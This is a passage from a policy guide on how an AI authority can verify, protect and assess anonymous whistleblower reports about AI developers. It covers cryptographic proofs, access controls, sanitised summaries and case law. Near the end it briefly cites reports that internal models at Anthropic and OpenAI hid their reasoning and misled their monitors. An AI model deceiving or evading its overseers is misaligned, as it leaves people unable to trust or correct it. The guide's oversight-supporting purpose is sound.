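The authority repeats the public calculations, gets 4, 8 and 13, and checks that they add up to 25. An outsider could choose any two of the numbers but would then need a secret key to find the third. Ben could have produced the same signature by starting with 16 for Ana and 4 for Cho and solving for his own number. Cho could have produced it in the same way, so the signature does not reveal that Ana made it. A real ring signature uses numbers hundreds of digits long and a rule that is harder to cheat than addition.

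*HDKEM* (2026), a paper on secure key exchange, formally defines unforgeability and anonymity. A scheme is unforgeable if anyone without a secret key from the list has only a tiny probability of being able to sign a new message. It is anonymous if an observer trying to tell which of two people signed can do hardly better than guess. In the strong version, this holds even if the observer has both people's secret keys, which would matter if a developer collected its employees' devices and tried each key in turn.

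*Central Bank Digital Currencies* (2026) explains that Ana does not need Ben's or Cho's permission, and that nobody has to manage the group. The same paper warns that anyone who sees the signature can also see the list of ring members.

A source also needs a list of colleagues with public keys. Many programmers publish keys on the code-sharing site GitHub, and existing software can make ring signatures from them. She could list everyone who has contributed to her employer's public code. If her secret key is on her own computer, signing leaves no trace on company systems. But some contributors may be outsiders, and a policy adviser or lawyer at the company probably has no key on GitHub.

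The signature does not stop the content of the report from identifying the source. In the earlier made-up example, only nine of the developer's 4,000 staff could have known all three facts, and a signature from a ring of all 4,000 would leave the same nine suspects. A smaller ring can shorten that list. If the ring contains only the 1,200 staff with usable keys, and only three of the nine are among them, a developer that saw the signature could cut its list from nine to three.

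A ring of exactly those nine people would be far better evidence, since it would prove that the sender had access to the memo. The developer would also learn nothing from the ring that it could not work out from the full report. But the source would need a public key for each of her eight colleagues, and asking for one would attract attention. Whichever ring the source uses, the authority should keep the signature out of anything the developer may see.

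One employee can also sign two reports and look like two insiders. To prevent this, designers can make signatures linkable, so that an authority can tell when the same key made both. *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption* (Yu, Jie and Li, 2025) proposes a whistleblowing system with linkable signatures that can also trace people who make malicious reports. A source who used it would have to trust whoever has the power to trace her, and their judgment of what is malicious. Linkability can also help expose a source, because in many linkable schemes a developer that obtained an employee's secret key could check whether that key had made the signature.

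### Checking that an email is genuine

When an employee writes to an outside address, the company's mail server normally adds a signature to the message using DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a standard against spam and forged senders. The server computes a short fingerprint of the text, combines it with details such as the sender and the date, and signs the result with the company's secret key. The recipient's mail provider looks up the company's public key online and checks the signature. If someone changes a word of the signed text, the fingerprint no longer matches.

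DKIM signatures can help authenticate leaked documents, a use their inventors did not intend. *KeyForge* (2019) treats this side effect as a problem because it lets thieves prove that stolen emails are real. The paper proposes signatures that would still stop spam but would not let anyone prove later who had sent a stolen message. If mail providers adopted them, authorities would also lose this way of confirming who sent an email.

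Suppose a manager at a developer emailed an outside evaluator asking it to leave a bad result out of its report. If a source at the evaluator gives the authority the original email, the authority can confirm, without contacting the developer, that the message left the developer's server in exactly that form. The authority cannot confirm that the result was as bad as the email implies, or that the manager wrote the email, since someone else may have used the account.

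The check needs the complete electronic original, because a screenshot or printout has no usable signature. If an employee forwards an email to her private address, the server signs her new message, and she could have edited the forwarded text before sending it. Messages between colleagues may never be signed, and internal memos and Slack posts have no signature. Much of the evidence in a safety report is likely to come from internal communications like these.

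The original email also shows who received it, and the recipient will often be the source. Forwarding it to a private address records the date and that address in the company's mail log. A valid signature does not enlarge the pool of possible sources. If the email went to two people, the developer has two suspects as soon as it learns that the authority has the text.

### Proving a company email address

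A source can also use a DKIM signature to prove that she has an email address at the developer. Trapp describes a prototype that generates a random shopping list, which the source emails from her work address to her private one. She then downloads the email and uploads it to the prototype. A server checks the signature and gives her a digital credential confirming that she controls an address at the developer. Without the random list, anyone who had ever received an email from the developer could submit that email and pass as its author.

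The email looks to the employer like an ordinary note to self, but the employer keeps a record of it. The prototype's code is also public, so a determined security team could learn what the lists look like and search for them. The server that checks the email presumably also receives the full address, including the source's name.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, can keep the source's address hidden from the authority. The source's own computer runs the DKIM check and produces a proof that the check succeeded and that the sender's address ended in the developer's domain. The authority verifies the proof with the developer's public key. It learns the domain, but not the name in front of it or the text of the email. The message board Proof of Organization already uses this method to let people post as employees of a company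 without revealing who they are.

*Proactively Accountable Anonymous Messaging in Verdict* (2012) uses simpler proofs of the same family, in which someone shows that she knows a secret number x. She has published y = gˣ, where g is a number everyone knows. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a very large prime, so nobody can feasibly work back from y to x. The basic proof has three phases:

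1. Commitment: she picks a random number k and sends t = gᵏ.
2. Challenge: the authority replies with a random number c.
3. Response: she sends r = k + cx, and the authority checks that gʳ = t × yᶜ.

The random k hides x in the response. Someone who did not know x could prepare an answer for one particular challenge, but would almost certainly receive a different one. Software can compute the challenge by applying a hash function (the kind of calculation that produces fingerprints) to the commitment, so that the whole proof fits in a single message. The prover can also use the method to show that she knows at least one of several secrets without revealing which one, much as a ring signature does. Proofs about emails require far more calculation, but they also rely on hidden values and challenges that the prover can't predict.

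The source may be able to use an old work email to a friend instead of sending a new one, if the friend gives her the original and the proof establishes that she was the sender. The proof must not include the email's fingerprint, because the developer has its own copy of every message and could look for a match. An old email proves only that she had the address on that date, and she may have left since.

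Trapp's team built another prototype for people who would rather not use their work account. LinkedIn and GitHub already ask users to confirm their work email. With a browser extension based on the open-source tool TLSNotary, a source can prove that LinkedIn's server sent her browser a page confirming her email address at the company, while hiding her name and the full address. This also works for former employees who confirmed the address before they left. The proof gives the employer no new information, and the authority relies on LinkedIn's check of the email address.

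A further prototype tests whether the source is on the company's network. Large organisations use known blocks of internet addresses, so a server can recognise a visitor from, say, Google. The company would normally see the visit, so the prototype uses domain fronting, in which the connection appears to go to a large, harmless site, and an instruction inside the encrypted traffic sends it on to the verification server. The server then issues a signed token saying that an anonymous user was recently on that company's network. Guests on the office network could get a token too, and small companies may not have a recognisable address block. On a work laptop, monitoring software may see the request before the laptop encrypts it.

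Citing Psst's fieldwork, Trapp says outsiders rarely pose as insiders at big tech companies and government agencies. She adds that lawyers and journalists would weed out false reports later. She gives no figures and describes no case in which an authority accepted one of these proofs.

In the example, proving that the source works at the developer doesn't expose her further, because the developer already suspects its own 4,000 staff. It also does little to help the authority, which wants to know whether she could have seen the memo. Such proofs are even less useful to outside evaluators, who may have no email address at the developer. Proving that a source works for Apollo Research, which is sending six people to OpenAI, would also narrow the pool of suspects far more than proving that the source works at OpenAI.

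### Questions that test inside knowledge

An authority can also ask an anonymous source about things that most employees know and outsiders don't, such as what staff call the internal system for booking computing time. The authority needs a way to check the answer without asking the developer. It may have learned the answer during an earlier inspection, or former employees may know it.

Suppose that 90% of the developer's staff can answer such a question and 10% of impostors would guess right or find the answer online. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the sender is an insider by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the authority starts with even odds, one correct answer raises them to 9 to 1, or a 90% probability, and two raise them to 81 to 1, or about 99%. The result for two answers assumes that the questions are independent, but an impostor with a leaked staff handbook might answer both, and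 so might someone who left the company a year ago.

The authority should ask about common knowledge, because correct answers then reveal little about who the source is. Knowing a fact that 3,600 of 4,000 employees know reveals only 0.15 bits (log₂ 4,000/3,600). A correct answer about the memo, which went to 20 people, would be more convincing evidence that the source is an insider, but it would reveal 7.6 bits. Questions about the source's manager, start date or desk can identify her outright.

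The answers endanger the source only if they leak, but the authority can't rule out a leak. If the law allows, it can delete the answers and record only that the source passed the test. It can also use multiple-choice questions, so that the source's writing style doesn't give her away.

The authority's test questions can give information away. A developer that suspects an investigation could pose as an anonymous insider to see what the authority asks. The authority should therefore keep details from other reports out of its test questions. Open questions are also safer than multiple-choice questions, because the choices would include the true answer.

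Real insiders will sometimes answer these questions wrong. A contractor may never have used the booking system, and staff at a company that restricts information by project have less shared knowledge to ask about. A wrong answer is a reason to ask another question before giving up on the report. Nobody seems to have published a trial of how well such questions separate insiders from impostors, so an authority has to guess how often each would answer correctly.

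### The methods compared

| Method | What it proves | Who learns the identity | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way mailbox | The sender has the original login | Nobody, unless the source gives a name | The source loses the login, or her employer finds it |
| Lawyer reporting to the SEC | A lawyer has checked who the source is | The lawyer, and the SEC before it pays an award | The lawyer makes a mistake, or the SEC demands the signed form |
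| Psst | Whatever Psst itself has checked | Usually the lawyer, if the source asks for one | The authority can't repeat the check, or a court orders disclosure |
| Third Opinion | Nothing about the sender | Nobody, if the question is general enough | An expert recognises the case |
| Ring signature | Someone on a list signed the report | Nobody, unless the scheme allows tracing | The list is short, or it overlaps with few of the suspects |
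| DKIM signature on an email | The signed text left the company's server unaltered | Often the authority, from the recipient's address | The source has only a screenshot, or the email was internal |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an email address | The source had an address at the company | Nobody | The proof contains a fingerprint that the company can match |
| LinkedIn page proved with TLSNotary | LinkedIn confirmed a company address | Nobody new, since LinkedIn already has the profile | LinkedIn's information is out of date |
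| Network check | Someone was on the company's network | Nobody, if the disguise works | The user was a guest, or the employer monitors the laptop |
| Knowledge test | The sender knows what insiders know | The authority, if the answers are too specific | A former employee passes, or a real insider fails |

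## Limiting who inside the authority sees the report

Everyone at the authority who reads a report can expose its source, through a careless remark, a misdirected email or a deliberate leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader independently has a 1% chance of exposing the source. The chance that at least one of n readers does so is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. At that rate, an authority that handled 100 reports a year would expose about 3 sources a year if 3 people read each report, and about 26 if 30 people did.

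In practice the risks are not independent. If a team keeps its files in one badly secured folder, one break-in can expose the source even if only two people have read the report. The risk also depends on what each person reads. If 3 people see the original at a risk of 1% each, and 27 others see a version without identifying details at 0.1% each, the total risk is about 6%. An authority can therefore involve many people in a case, as long as few of them see the original.

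### Dividing the work

Nobody seems to have published a full division of roles for reports about AI developers, but the European Central Bank (ECB) has a simple one for reports about banks. According to its privacy statement, the unit that receives a report decides whether it is relevant but does not investigate it. The unit then forwards all or part of the report to the right department or national supervisor with a note. The note leaves out the source's personal data unless she explicitly agrees or a court orders otherwise. Even if she has agreed, a national supervisor that wants her details must give reasons that the ECB finds relevant and proportionate.

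An authority for AI could go further and use four roles. Only an intake officer would know the source's name, hold the original files and exchange messages with her, so her name wouldn't be passed on with the case. But the case would stall whenever he was ill, so he would need a deputy who also knows the name or can look it up.

A second person reads the report with the source's name removed and writes the sanitised summary, a version edited so that it doesn't identify her. An intake officer who has corresponded with the source for weeks may stop noticing which phrases could identify her, or may add something she told him in passing. He is still the right person to check the draft, because he knows who she is. This arrangement takes an extra day or more, and one more person sees nearly the whole report. The second person may also cut a detail that only an engineer would recognise as important.

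Technical reviewers get only the claims they have to assess, such as whether a particular test score indicates danger. This makes it harder for them to recognise the project or the people on it, but they also can't spot problems outside those claims. A reviewer who saw the whole report might notice that the test used an early version of the model, so the result means little.

Case handlers, who deal with the developer, get only the summary and the reviewers' opinions, so they can't accidentally reveal the rest of the report in an interview. But this also means they can't tell which questions could expose the source. One of them might ask the source's manager about an event that only the source witnessed. The intake officer therefore has to check every question and document before it goes to the developer, which slows down every round of questions.

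If a source warns that a company will release a dangerous model tomorrow, the authority has no time for these steps. It should decide in advance who may give a case handler the full report in an emergency, and that person should record the reason.

Unless an authority plans who will receive reports, they may reach whoever happens to open the post. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, write that by default there may be no clear chain of command for processing what AI whistleblowers disclose. They recommend a designated hotline or office, and suggest that handling the information properly may matter even more than protecting sources from retaliation.

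### What the law requires

Under Article 16 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, only "authorised staff members competent to receive or follow up on reports" may learn who the source is, unless she explicitly consents. The article, which covers both internal and external reports, applies the same limit to any information from which someone could deduce her identity, with an exception for some investigations and court proceedings. The limit excludes colleagues at the same authority who do not work on reports. An official who tells such a colleague the source's job title and the date of a meeting she attended may break the rule even without naming her.

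The Directive also requires authorities to designate and train the staff who handle reports. If anyone else at the authority receives a report by mistake, they must forward it unaltered to those staff and not disclose anything that might identify the source.

The SEC's confidentiality rule, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids the agency to disclose information "that could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower". It covers only people who used the SEC's official procedure for submitting information, so a source who phones an SEC lawyer she knows may not qualify. On its face, the rule does not restrict which SEC staff may read a report, a point on which the Directive is stricter.

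However, the Directive does not bind the EU's own institutions, including the AI Office. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how those institutions handle personal data, points this out in its *Guidelines on processing personal information within a whistleblowing procedure* (2019). The institutions must follow a separate data protection regulation, which requires security appropriate to the risk. AIWI reports that the AI Office has voluntarily committed to the Directive's confidentiality standards and is the first EU-level body to do so. The Office could presumably drop this commitment more easily than a legal duty.

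The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page promises "documented internal procedures" to protect identities, and Pingen lists restricted internal access among the Office's commitments. Neither mentions the three dedicated staff or the consent rule that AIWI describes. The Commission's *Whistleblower tool* page for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, promises encryption but does not specify which staff read reports.

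Three people would be a small share of the AI Office, which employs more than 125 according to the European Commission. At the illustrative risk of 1% per reader, opening every report to 125 people would give a 72% chance of exposure. But lawyers and engineers have to act on the reports, so the three people who receive them are probably not the only ones who read them. The amount of each report that the three pass on to colleagues therefore matters as much as their small number.

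### Writing a sanitised summary

Intelligence agencies use tearline reports, among other methods, to share information without revealing its source. The full report, for a few readers, appears above a line. The version below the line gives the substance but omits the source and the method of collection, so the agency can send it to people with a lower security clearance. The name comes from the idea of tearing the page at the line. Because the agency writes the shareable version in advance, nobody has to improvise one when a colleague urgently needs the information.

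Deleting a whistleblower's name is seldom enough to hide her identity. The EDPS describes an employee who faces serious accusations and asks an EU institution for all the personal information it holds about him. Much of it is in the whistleblower's testimony, and the events described there would identify her even without her name. The EDPS advises the institution to delay the release. In a similar example, it advises giving only a general reason for withholding information, because mentioning the risk of retaliation would confirm that there is a whistleblower.

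The following invented report expands the earlier example of a developer with 4,000 staff:

> I was the only person at the launch review on 12 March who objected. The model completed 37.4% of the attack tasks in our cyber eval (run 7, finished at 2 a.m. on the 9th), and our own limit is 20%. Dana said we should "park" the number. She wrote in a memo on the 14th that the outside testers shouldn't get it because they'd "only want to rerun everything". The public safety report says our tests "found no cause for concern". I helped build this eval and I'm ashamed of how we used it.

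A summary for the case handler, who already knows which developer and model it concerns, could read:

> The source saw the result of an internal test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The result was nearly twice the limit the developer had set for itself. The developer's public safety report says its tests "found no cause for concern".

| Original detail | Summary | Reason for the change |
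|---|---|---|
| The only person who objected | Omitted | It identifies one person and has no bearing on the test result |
| The launch review on 12 March | Omitted | The developer has a list of who attended |
| Run 7, finished at 2 a.m. on the 9th | "An internal test" | Few people may have been watching that run |
| 37.4%, with a limit of 20% | "Nearly twice the limit" | The last digit could be the mark in a marked copy |
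| Dana's remark about parking the number | Omitted | Only the people in the room heard it |
| The memo of the 14th | Omitted | It went to 20 people |
| The quotation from the safety report | Unchanged | Anyone can read the safety report |
| Having helped to build the test, and being ashamed | Omitted | It points to a small team and to someone with a motive |

The original report points to the one person who objected, but the summary could have come from any of the 140 people who could open the evaluation results. Any of them could have noticed that the result contradicted the public safety report, so the accusation no longer depends on the meeting or the memo.

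Without the memo, though, the case handler lacks the best evidence that the company withheld the result on purpose, and may treat the missing result as an oversight that can wait. The intake officer should therefore keep a list of the facts left out of the summary, and release one when the case needs it and he has worked out how to use it safely. He can also tell the case handler in person that the file contains evidence of intent. If he put that in the summary, anyone who leaked or stole it would learn that the source had seen something in writing.

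A technical reviewer needs even less information. The authority could ask the reviewer how worrying it would be if a model completed 30–40% of the tasks in this kind of test, without naming the developer. The range includes the true figure but hides any digits the developer may have altered to trace a leak.

If the authority can still reach the source, it should show her the summary before anyone else reads it. She may know that only four people had been told the limit was 20%, which the writer could not have guessed.

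### Reviewers with ties to AI developers

The people best able to judge such a report often have ties to the company it accuses. Many experts on dangerous capabilities have worked for a developer, and some probably still hold its shares. Others may hope to work for one. Independent evaluation firms depend on developers for access to models, and some work with OpenAI by agreement. If a report accused OpenAI, a reviewer from one of those firms would be assessing a claim against a company that can decide whether to renew the firm's agreement.

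A reviewer with such ties might play down a serious result or mention the case to a former colleague. A reviewer who left a developer after a dispute may instead be too ready to believe the worst about it. There don't seem to be any published conflict-of-interest rules specifically for people who review insider reports about AI developers.

The authority should collect the usual declarations of interest from reviewers in advance, covering every developer. If an official waits for a case and then asks an expert whether she has any ties to Anthropic, she learns that the authority is probably looking at Anthropic. The declarations should include past employers, shares, job applications and close friends, and the authority should ask for updates regularly, because a reviewer may receive a job offer in the middle of a case.

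Excluding everyone with a connection could leave nobody who understands the subject. The authority could apply its strictest rules to people who see the original report and looser ones to those who only answer a general question. The AI Office employs technology specialists, so it has less need for outside experts. Under the consent rule that AIWI describes, outside experts should still receive nothing that identifies the source unless she agrees.

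### Processing reports with AI tools

An official may use a language model to summarise a long report, and the model may come from the company the report accuses. If the official pastes a report about OpenAI into an ordinary ChatGPT account, OpenAI will have the text on its servers. This danger is an inference from how such products work, and no public case appears to show a developer finding a source this way.

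Public bodies use AI developers' models for sensitive work. The European Commission runs an assistant called GPT@EC, which can send questions to models from OpenAI and the French company Mistral. In a data protection notice, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) says its staff may use the assistant for all their tasks, including investigations and enforcement. The European Ombudsman's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025) describes a pilot in which staff can use OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise large documents but not to prioritise complaints or decide whether they are admissible. Nothing in these documents indicates that the AI Office's staff put insider reports through GPT@EC.

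GPT@EC has stronger protections than an ordinary account. According to the EDPS notice, the OpenAI models run on Microsoft's cloud, which does not store the questions or answers, and contracts bar the cloud companies from viewing them. That would probably keep a report about OpenAI away from OpenAI. But if the report accused Microsoft, the authority would be relying on a contract with the accused company. GPT@EC also offers models that run on the Commission's own servers, and these are safer for insider reports. Even then, each use can create another copy of the report, because the assistant's audit logs include encrypted chats and are kept for a year.

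A language model on the authority's own servers could help reword the report in a neutral style, which would remove some of the source's habits of phrasing. A person still has to check the result, because software that removes names may leave in a phrase like "the only person who objected" that identifies someone.

The company that supplies the reporting platform may also use AI. EthicsPortal's *Whistleblower reports do not belong inside an LLM* (2026) says that seven platforms sold in the EU advertise AI features such as report summaries, and that only one names the company behind its models. EthicsPortal sells a competing product without AI, so it has an interest in making this sound alarming. An authority should ask its supplier whether the platform uses AI, and whose models it runs on, before the first report arrives.

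### The Pipeline Trading Systems case

In April 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC had inadvertently exposed a source during its investigation of Pipeline Trading Systems, which ran stock-trading platforms. The source was Peter Earle, a former trader at a Pipeline affiliate. Pipeline had settled with the agency on 24 October 2011, according to Orrick's *And the Whistle Blows…*.

According to Compliance Week's summary of the Journal's account, an SEC lawyer questioning an executive showed him a notebook in which Earle had jotted down trades, calls and meetings. The executive, who had been Earle's supervisor, recognised the handwriting and later told colleagues, "Pete's the whistleblower."

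The SEC denied that it had exposed anyone. *The SEC and Whitleblowers*, from The Race to the Bottom, reprints a letter to the Journal from George Canellos, who ran the agency's New York office. He wrote that the lawyer had used the notebooks deliberately, after discussing it with his supervisor, who was in the room. According to Canellos, executives already widely knew that Earle had approached the SEC after losing his job, and several witnesses had brought it up themselves. The agency had also collected notes from all six or so of the affiliate's traders and shown the executive some of the others' notes. Canellos therefore thought that showing him the notes didn't reveal who was cooperating.

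In both accounts, an SEC lawyer showed Earle's handwriting to a man who had supervised him. The accounts differ on whether this told the company anything new. Even if Canellos is right, the agency still treated Earle's cooperation as confidential and had declined to confirm it. A rumour leaves an executive with some doubt, but seeing the suspect's own notebook in the SEC's hands may remove it. Mixing in the other traders' notes provides some cover, but not much when there are only six traders and one is already the main suspect.

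The supervisor's approval did not prevent any of this. A second opinion helps only if the second person asks who will see the document and what they will recognise. If the roles had been divided, the lawyer would have had to request the notebook from an intake officer, who would have asked who was attending the interview. On learning that Earle's former supervisor would be there, the officer could have insisted on a typed copy or asked Earle first. A typed copy has weaknesses too, because the executive might still have recognised the trades, and a witness can't confirm that it matches a notebook he has not seen.

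Training might have helped as well. Senator Grassley wrote to the SEC to ask whether it considered handwriting information that could betray a whistleblower, and whether its training covered the subject (Hamilton, 2012). He also asked whether it could discipline an employee who showed a source's handwriting to the target of an investigation. An authority for AI could ask its own staff the same questions about screenshots, file names and the wording of chat messages.

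### Detecting leaks inside the authority

The EDPS recommends that institutions limit access to whistleblowing files to those who need it, monitor who opens them on paper or on screen, and regularly review both the access logs and the access rights. This guidance is for EU institutions that receive reports about their own staff, but it would suit an outside authority equally well. When an institution has to retain reports for longer, the EDPS also considers it good practice to keep them outside the main case management system.

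To find improper access, someone has to compare the log with the list of people assigned to the case. Suppose 30 people have permission to open a file, 6 are assigned to it, and the log shows that 8 have opened it. The authority should ask the extra two why they opened it, and withdraw permission from the 24 people not assigned to the file. The reviewer should also look for printing, bulk downloads and searches for the source's name. If the authority reviews the logs only once a year, the source may have lost her job months before anyone notices the improper access.

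Logs are much worse at catching leaks by people who have a good reason to read the file. A 2009 report by the SEC's inspector general, mentioned in Compliance Week, found that one of the agency's lawyers had given JPMorgan Chase's counsel non-public information about a whistleblower, a compliance officer at the bank. JPMorgan then used it against the whistleblower in a case he had brought against the company. If the lawyer was working on the SEC's case, an access log would probably have shown nothing unusual. To catch this kind of leak, the authority also needs a record of what its staff send or say to the developer, and someone outside the case team has to read it.

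The authority can also give each reader a slightly different copy of the summary, a technique borrowed from developers. If a phrase unique to one copy turns up in a letter from the developer's lawyers, the authority knows whose copy to investigate first. The match does not prove that reader leaked it, since someone else may have taken the copy from their desk.

The source may notice a leak before the authority does, for example when her manager suddenly asks about her phone or moves her off a project. The intake officer should ask her about such changes whenever they are in contact, and tell her immediately if he finds a leak. She can then see a lawyer and save evidence of how the company treated her before it found out.

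The EDPS warns that a whistleblower is just as vulnerable after an institution closes the file, and the ECB keeps personal data from relevant reports about banks for 15 years. An authority will hire many new people in that time, and it has to make sure that joining the team doesn't automatically give them access to old files.

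## Judging whether the report is credible before contacting the developer

Before the authority asks the developer anything, it should estimate how likely the report is to be true. Each question puts the source at some risk, which is not worth taking for a report the authority could have disproved with a day's reading.

The authority also owes this step to the developer, which may have done nothing wrong. News of an investigation can drive away customers and investors, and a search for the source may put staff who never contacted anyone under suspicion. The developer can't defend itself at this stage because it doesn't know about the accusation, so an official has to look for innocent explanations on its behalf.

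### What an official can check from a desk

In the earlier hypothetical report about the cyberattack test, the source helped build the test. She says that the model completed 37.4% of the tasks, above the limit of 20%, and that a manager wrote a memo to keep the result from outside testers.

The official can split the report into claims and ask how the source could know each one. Someone who built the test would normally see the score. But the memo went to only 20 people, and the source doesn't explain how she knows what it says. She may have received it or heard about it from a colleague. The official should mark each claim as something she saw, heard or inferred. If an anonymous report combines an engineer's knowledge of a test with quotations from a board meeting, the official should ask how the source learned both, since few people have access to both.

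The dates should fit together. In her account, the test finished on 9 March, the review was on the 12th and the manager wrote the memo on the 14th, which is a sensible order. If the year was 2026, the 14th was a Saturday. People at AI companies work at weekends, so this proves nothing, but the official could ask about it. Small differences between two messages from the same source are normal, because honest people misremember.

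Arithmetic can also show whether a score is possible. If the test had 50 tasks and the model tried each one once, every possible score would be a multiple of 2%, so 37.4% would be impossible. If it tried each task ten times, 187 successes in 500 attempts would give exactly 37.4%. An impossible figure is a reason to ask how the company calculated the score. It might also mean that the company changed a digit to mark the copy.

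The official can compare a leaked document's layout, job titles and project names with those in genuine documents from earlier inspections or court cases. A memo dated March can't be genuine in that form if it uses a team name the company didn't adopt until June. The official usually learns more from a mismatch than from a match, because a forger can copy the layout of any public document. But a mismatch can be innocent if the source retyped the memo to protect herself.

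Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found, and safety frameworks, which list the results that would lead them to add safeguards or delay a release. Some also publish incident reports. The official can check whether such a test appears in these documents, whether anything in the framework corresponds to a 20% limit, and whether the system card covers the same version of the model. If a test appeared in the previous model's card but not in the new one, that is consistent with an accusation that the developer hid a result.

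Because the source accuses the company of misreporting the result, a different result in the system card does not disprove her claim. The card may, however, contain an innocent explanation for the discrepancy, for example that the company tested an early version and added safeguards before the release.

Sometimes the authority can reproduce the alleged behaviour on the public version of the model, which gives it evidence that does not depend on the source. That evidence concerns only what the model does, so the authority would still have to show that the company knew.

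Failing to reproduce the behaviour is weaker evidence than reproducing it. The company may have changed the model since, its filters may block the request, or the behaviour may be rare. If a model misbehaves in 1% of attempts, the chance of not seeing it in 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The authority would need about 300 attempts to bring that down to 5%.

The developer can usually see what people ask its models. Hundreds of questions about one kind of cyberattack, sent from a government account the week after someone reported it, would strongly suggest to the developer that an insider had spoken to the authority. If the developer has released the model for others to run, the authority can avoid this by testing a copy on its own machines. Otherwise, it could include the relevant questions in a broad set of tests that it runs on every developer's models.

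An authority cannot reproduce the reported behaviour if the company uses the model only internally, and some of the most serious claims concern such models. In 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI had hidden how they reached their answers or misled the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* summarises that report. An authority receiving the same claims could test the companies' public models for similar behaviour, but a negative result would provide almost no evidence about the internal ones.

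Most of these checks require someone who knows how developers test models. Ganz and Koch recommend that every agency receiving reports about AI have this expertise or ready access to it. Without it, an official may reject a true report because it sounds strange, or be persuaded by the technical language in a false one.

### How US courts weigh anonymous tips

An authority checking a report has to work out what it proves when part of an unknown person's story turns out to be true. American courts have long faced the same problem when deciding how far the police may rely on a tip from a stranger. Their decisions concern when officers may stop people or search their property, and are not standards for AI regulators.

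The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). Police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of selling drugs. The letter predicted that the wife would drive their car to Florida and the husband would fly down a few days later and drive it back full of drugs. An officer found that the husband had booked a flight. Federal agents then watched him land, spend the night in a motel room registered in his wife's name, and drive north with a woman the next morning. A judge issued a search warrant, and the police found marijuana in the car and the house.

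The agents had seen nothing illegal, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the warrant. It reasoned that an informant who is right about some things is more probably right about others. It also thought that only the couple, or someone who knew their plans, was likely to know about such an unusual trip, though it conceded that a talkative neighbour or a travel agent might have known. The letter wrongly said that the wife would fly home, when in fact she drove back with her husband. A dissenting judge thought this mistake undermined the whole tip, but the majority replied that it had never required informants to be infallible.

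Seven years later, in *Alabama v. White* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished details that anyone could know from details that few people know. An anonymous caller had said that a woman would leave a certain building in a brown Plymouth with a broken taillight and drive to a certain motel with about an ounce of cocaine in a brown case. Police found the car, followed her for four miles and stopped her just short of the motel. They found marijuana in the case and three milligrams of cocaine in her purse.

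The majority gave little weight to the description of the car, since anyone could have seen it parked outside. It gave more weight to the prediction of where she would drive, because few people know someone's plans, but it still called the case close. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that a neighbour may well know when someone leaves and where she goes. He wrote that, for all the court knew, she worked evenings at the motel, and that anyone who knew her well enough to hold a grudge could have made the same call.

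In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found him there, searched him and took a gun from his pocket. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the search was unlawful. The caller had described the young man correctly, but the court held that a tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality" and not merely help police to find the right person. The gun could not justify the search, because the court considered only what the officers knew beforehand.

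In the fuller text on FindLaw, the judges also describe *White* as borderline, because someone can know a person's movements without knowing what she is hiding. They were less strict in 2014, when they accepted an emergency call from a woman who said that a truck had just run her off the road. She was at least describing something that had happened to her. The UNC School of Government's *Navarette v. California* also describes that decision as a close case, and SCOTUSblog's *Navarette v. California* reports that the vote was 5–4.

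In a report about an AI developer, the name of the head of safety is like the parked car. Someone inventing a report could easily look it up, so a correct name is almost no evidence that the report is true. The date of an unannounced release is more like the woman's route to the motel. If the source gives the right date in advance, she probably has inside knowledge or knows somebody who does, but she could still be wrong about the failed test. The best detail to confirm is one close to the wrongdoing, such as the existence of a test that the developer has never mentioned in public.

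The authority can also ask the source to predict something, such as what the next system card will leave out, and check the prediction when the card is published. This requires no contact with the developer, but the authority should not wait if the danger is immediate.

### How often anonymous and named reports prove correct

The best current figures come from NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers about 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells reporting systems to employers and collects data from them. At the median organisation, investigators found that 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones were at least partly correct. Both figures have hardly changed since 2023.

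Anonymous reports may do worse because investigators can't ask anyone where to look. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after sending their report. NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, so the 34% doesn't just reflect reports that were too vague. But an investigator who searches in the wrong place and finds nothing may well record a true report as unsubstantiated.

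Part of the gap may also come from what people report anonymously. In the data, 43% of all reports about uncivil behaviour at work were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 48% of all reports on that subject. For product quality and safety, 18% of reports were anonymous and 69% were confirmed. For data privacy, 8% were anonymous and 74% were confirmed. Disputes between colleagues are hard to prove whoever reports them, so anonymous reports would be confirmed less often even if the people making them were just as truthful.

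Confirmation rates also vary by how a report is made. At the median organisation, investigators confirmed 39% of online reports and 33% of telephone hotline reports, even though more of the online reports were anonymous (71%, compared with 50%). People who write a report may give more detail than people who phone, or may report different things.

These figures are a weak guide to reports about AI developers. The organisations investigated themselves, and some may have cleared their own managers too quickly. Most of the reports did not concern technology, and many came from healthcare. NAVEX also has a commercial interest in showing that anonymous reporting works. Still, a third is a lot of true reports, so an authority that ignored every anonymous one would probably miss many real problems.

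### Updating the probability

An authority can use odds to combine such a starting figure with the findings of its desk research. If it thinks a report has a 30% chance of being true (an invented figure, but close to NAVEX's 34%), the odds are 3 to 7.

Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the report is true by its likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the report is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the report is false.

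1. The source proves that she works at the developer. The authority judges this twice as likely if the report is true, so the odds become 6 to 7, or 46%.
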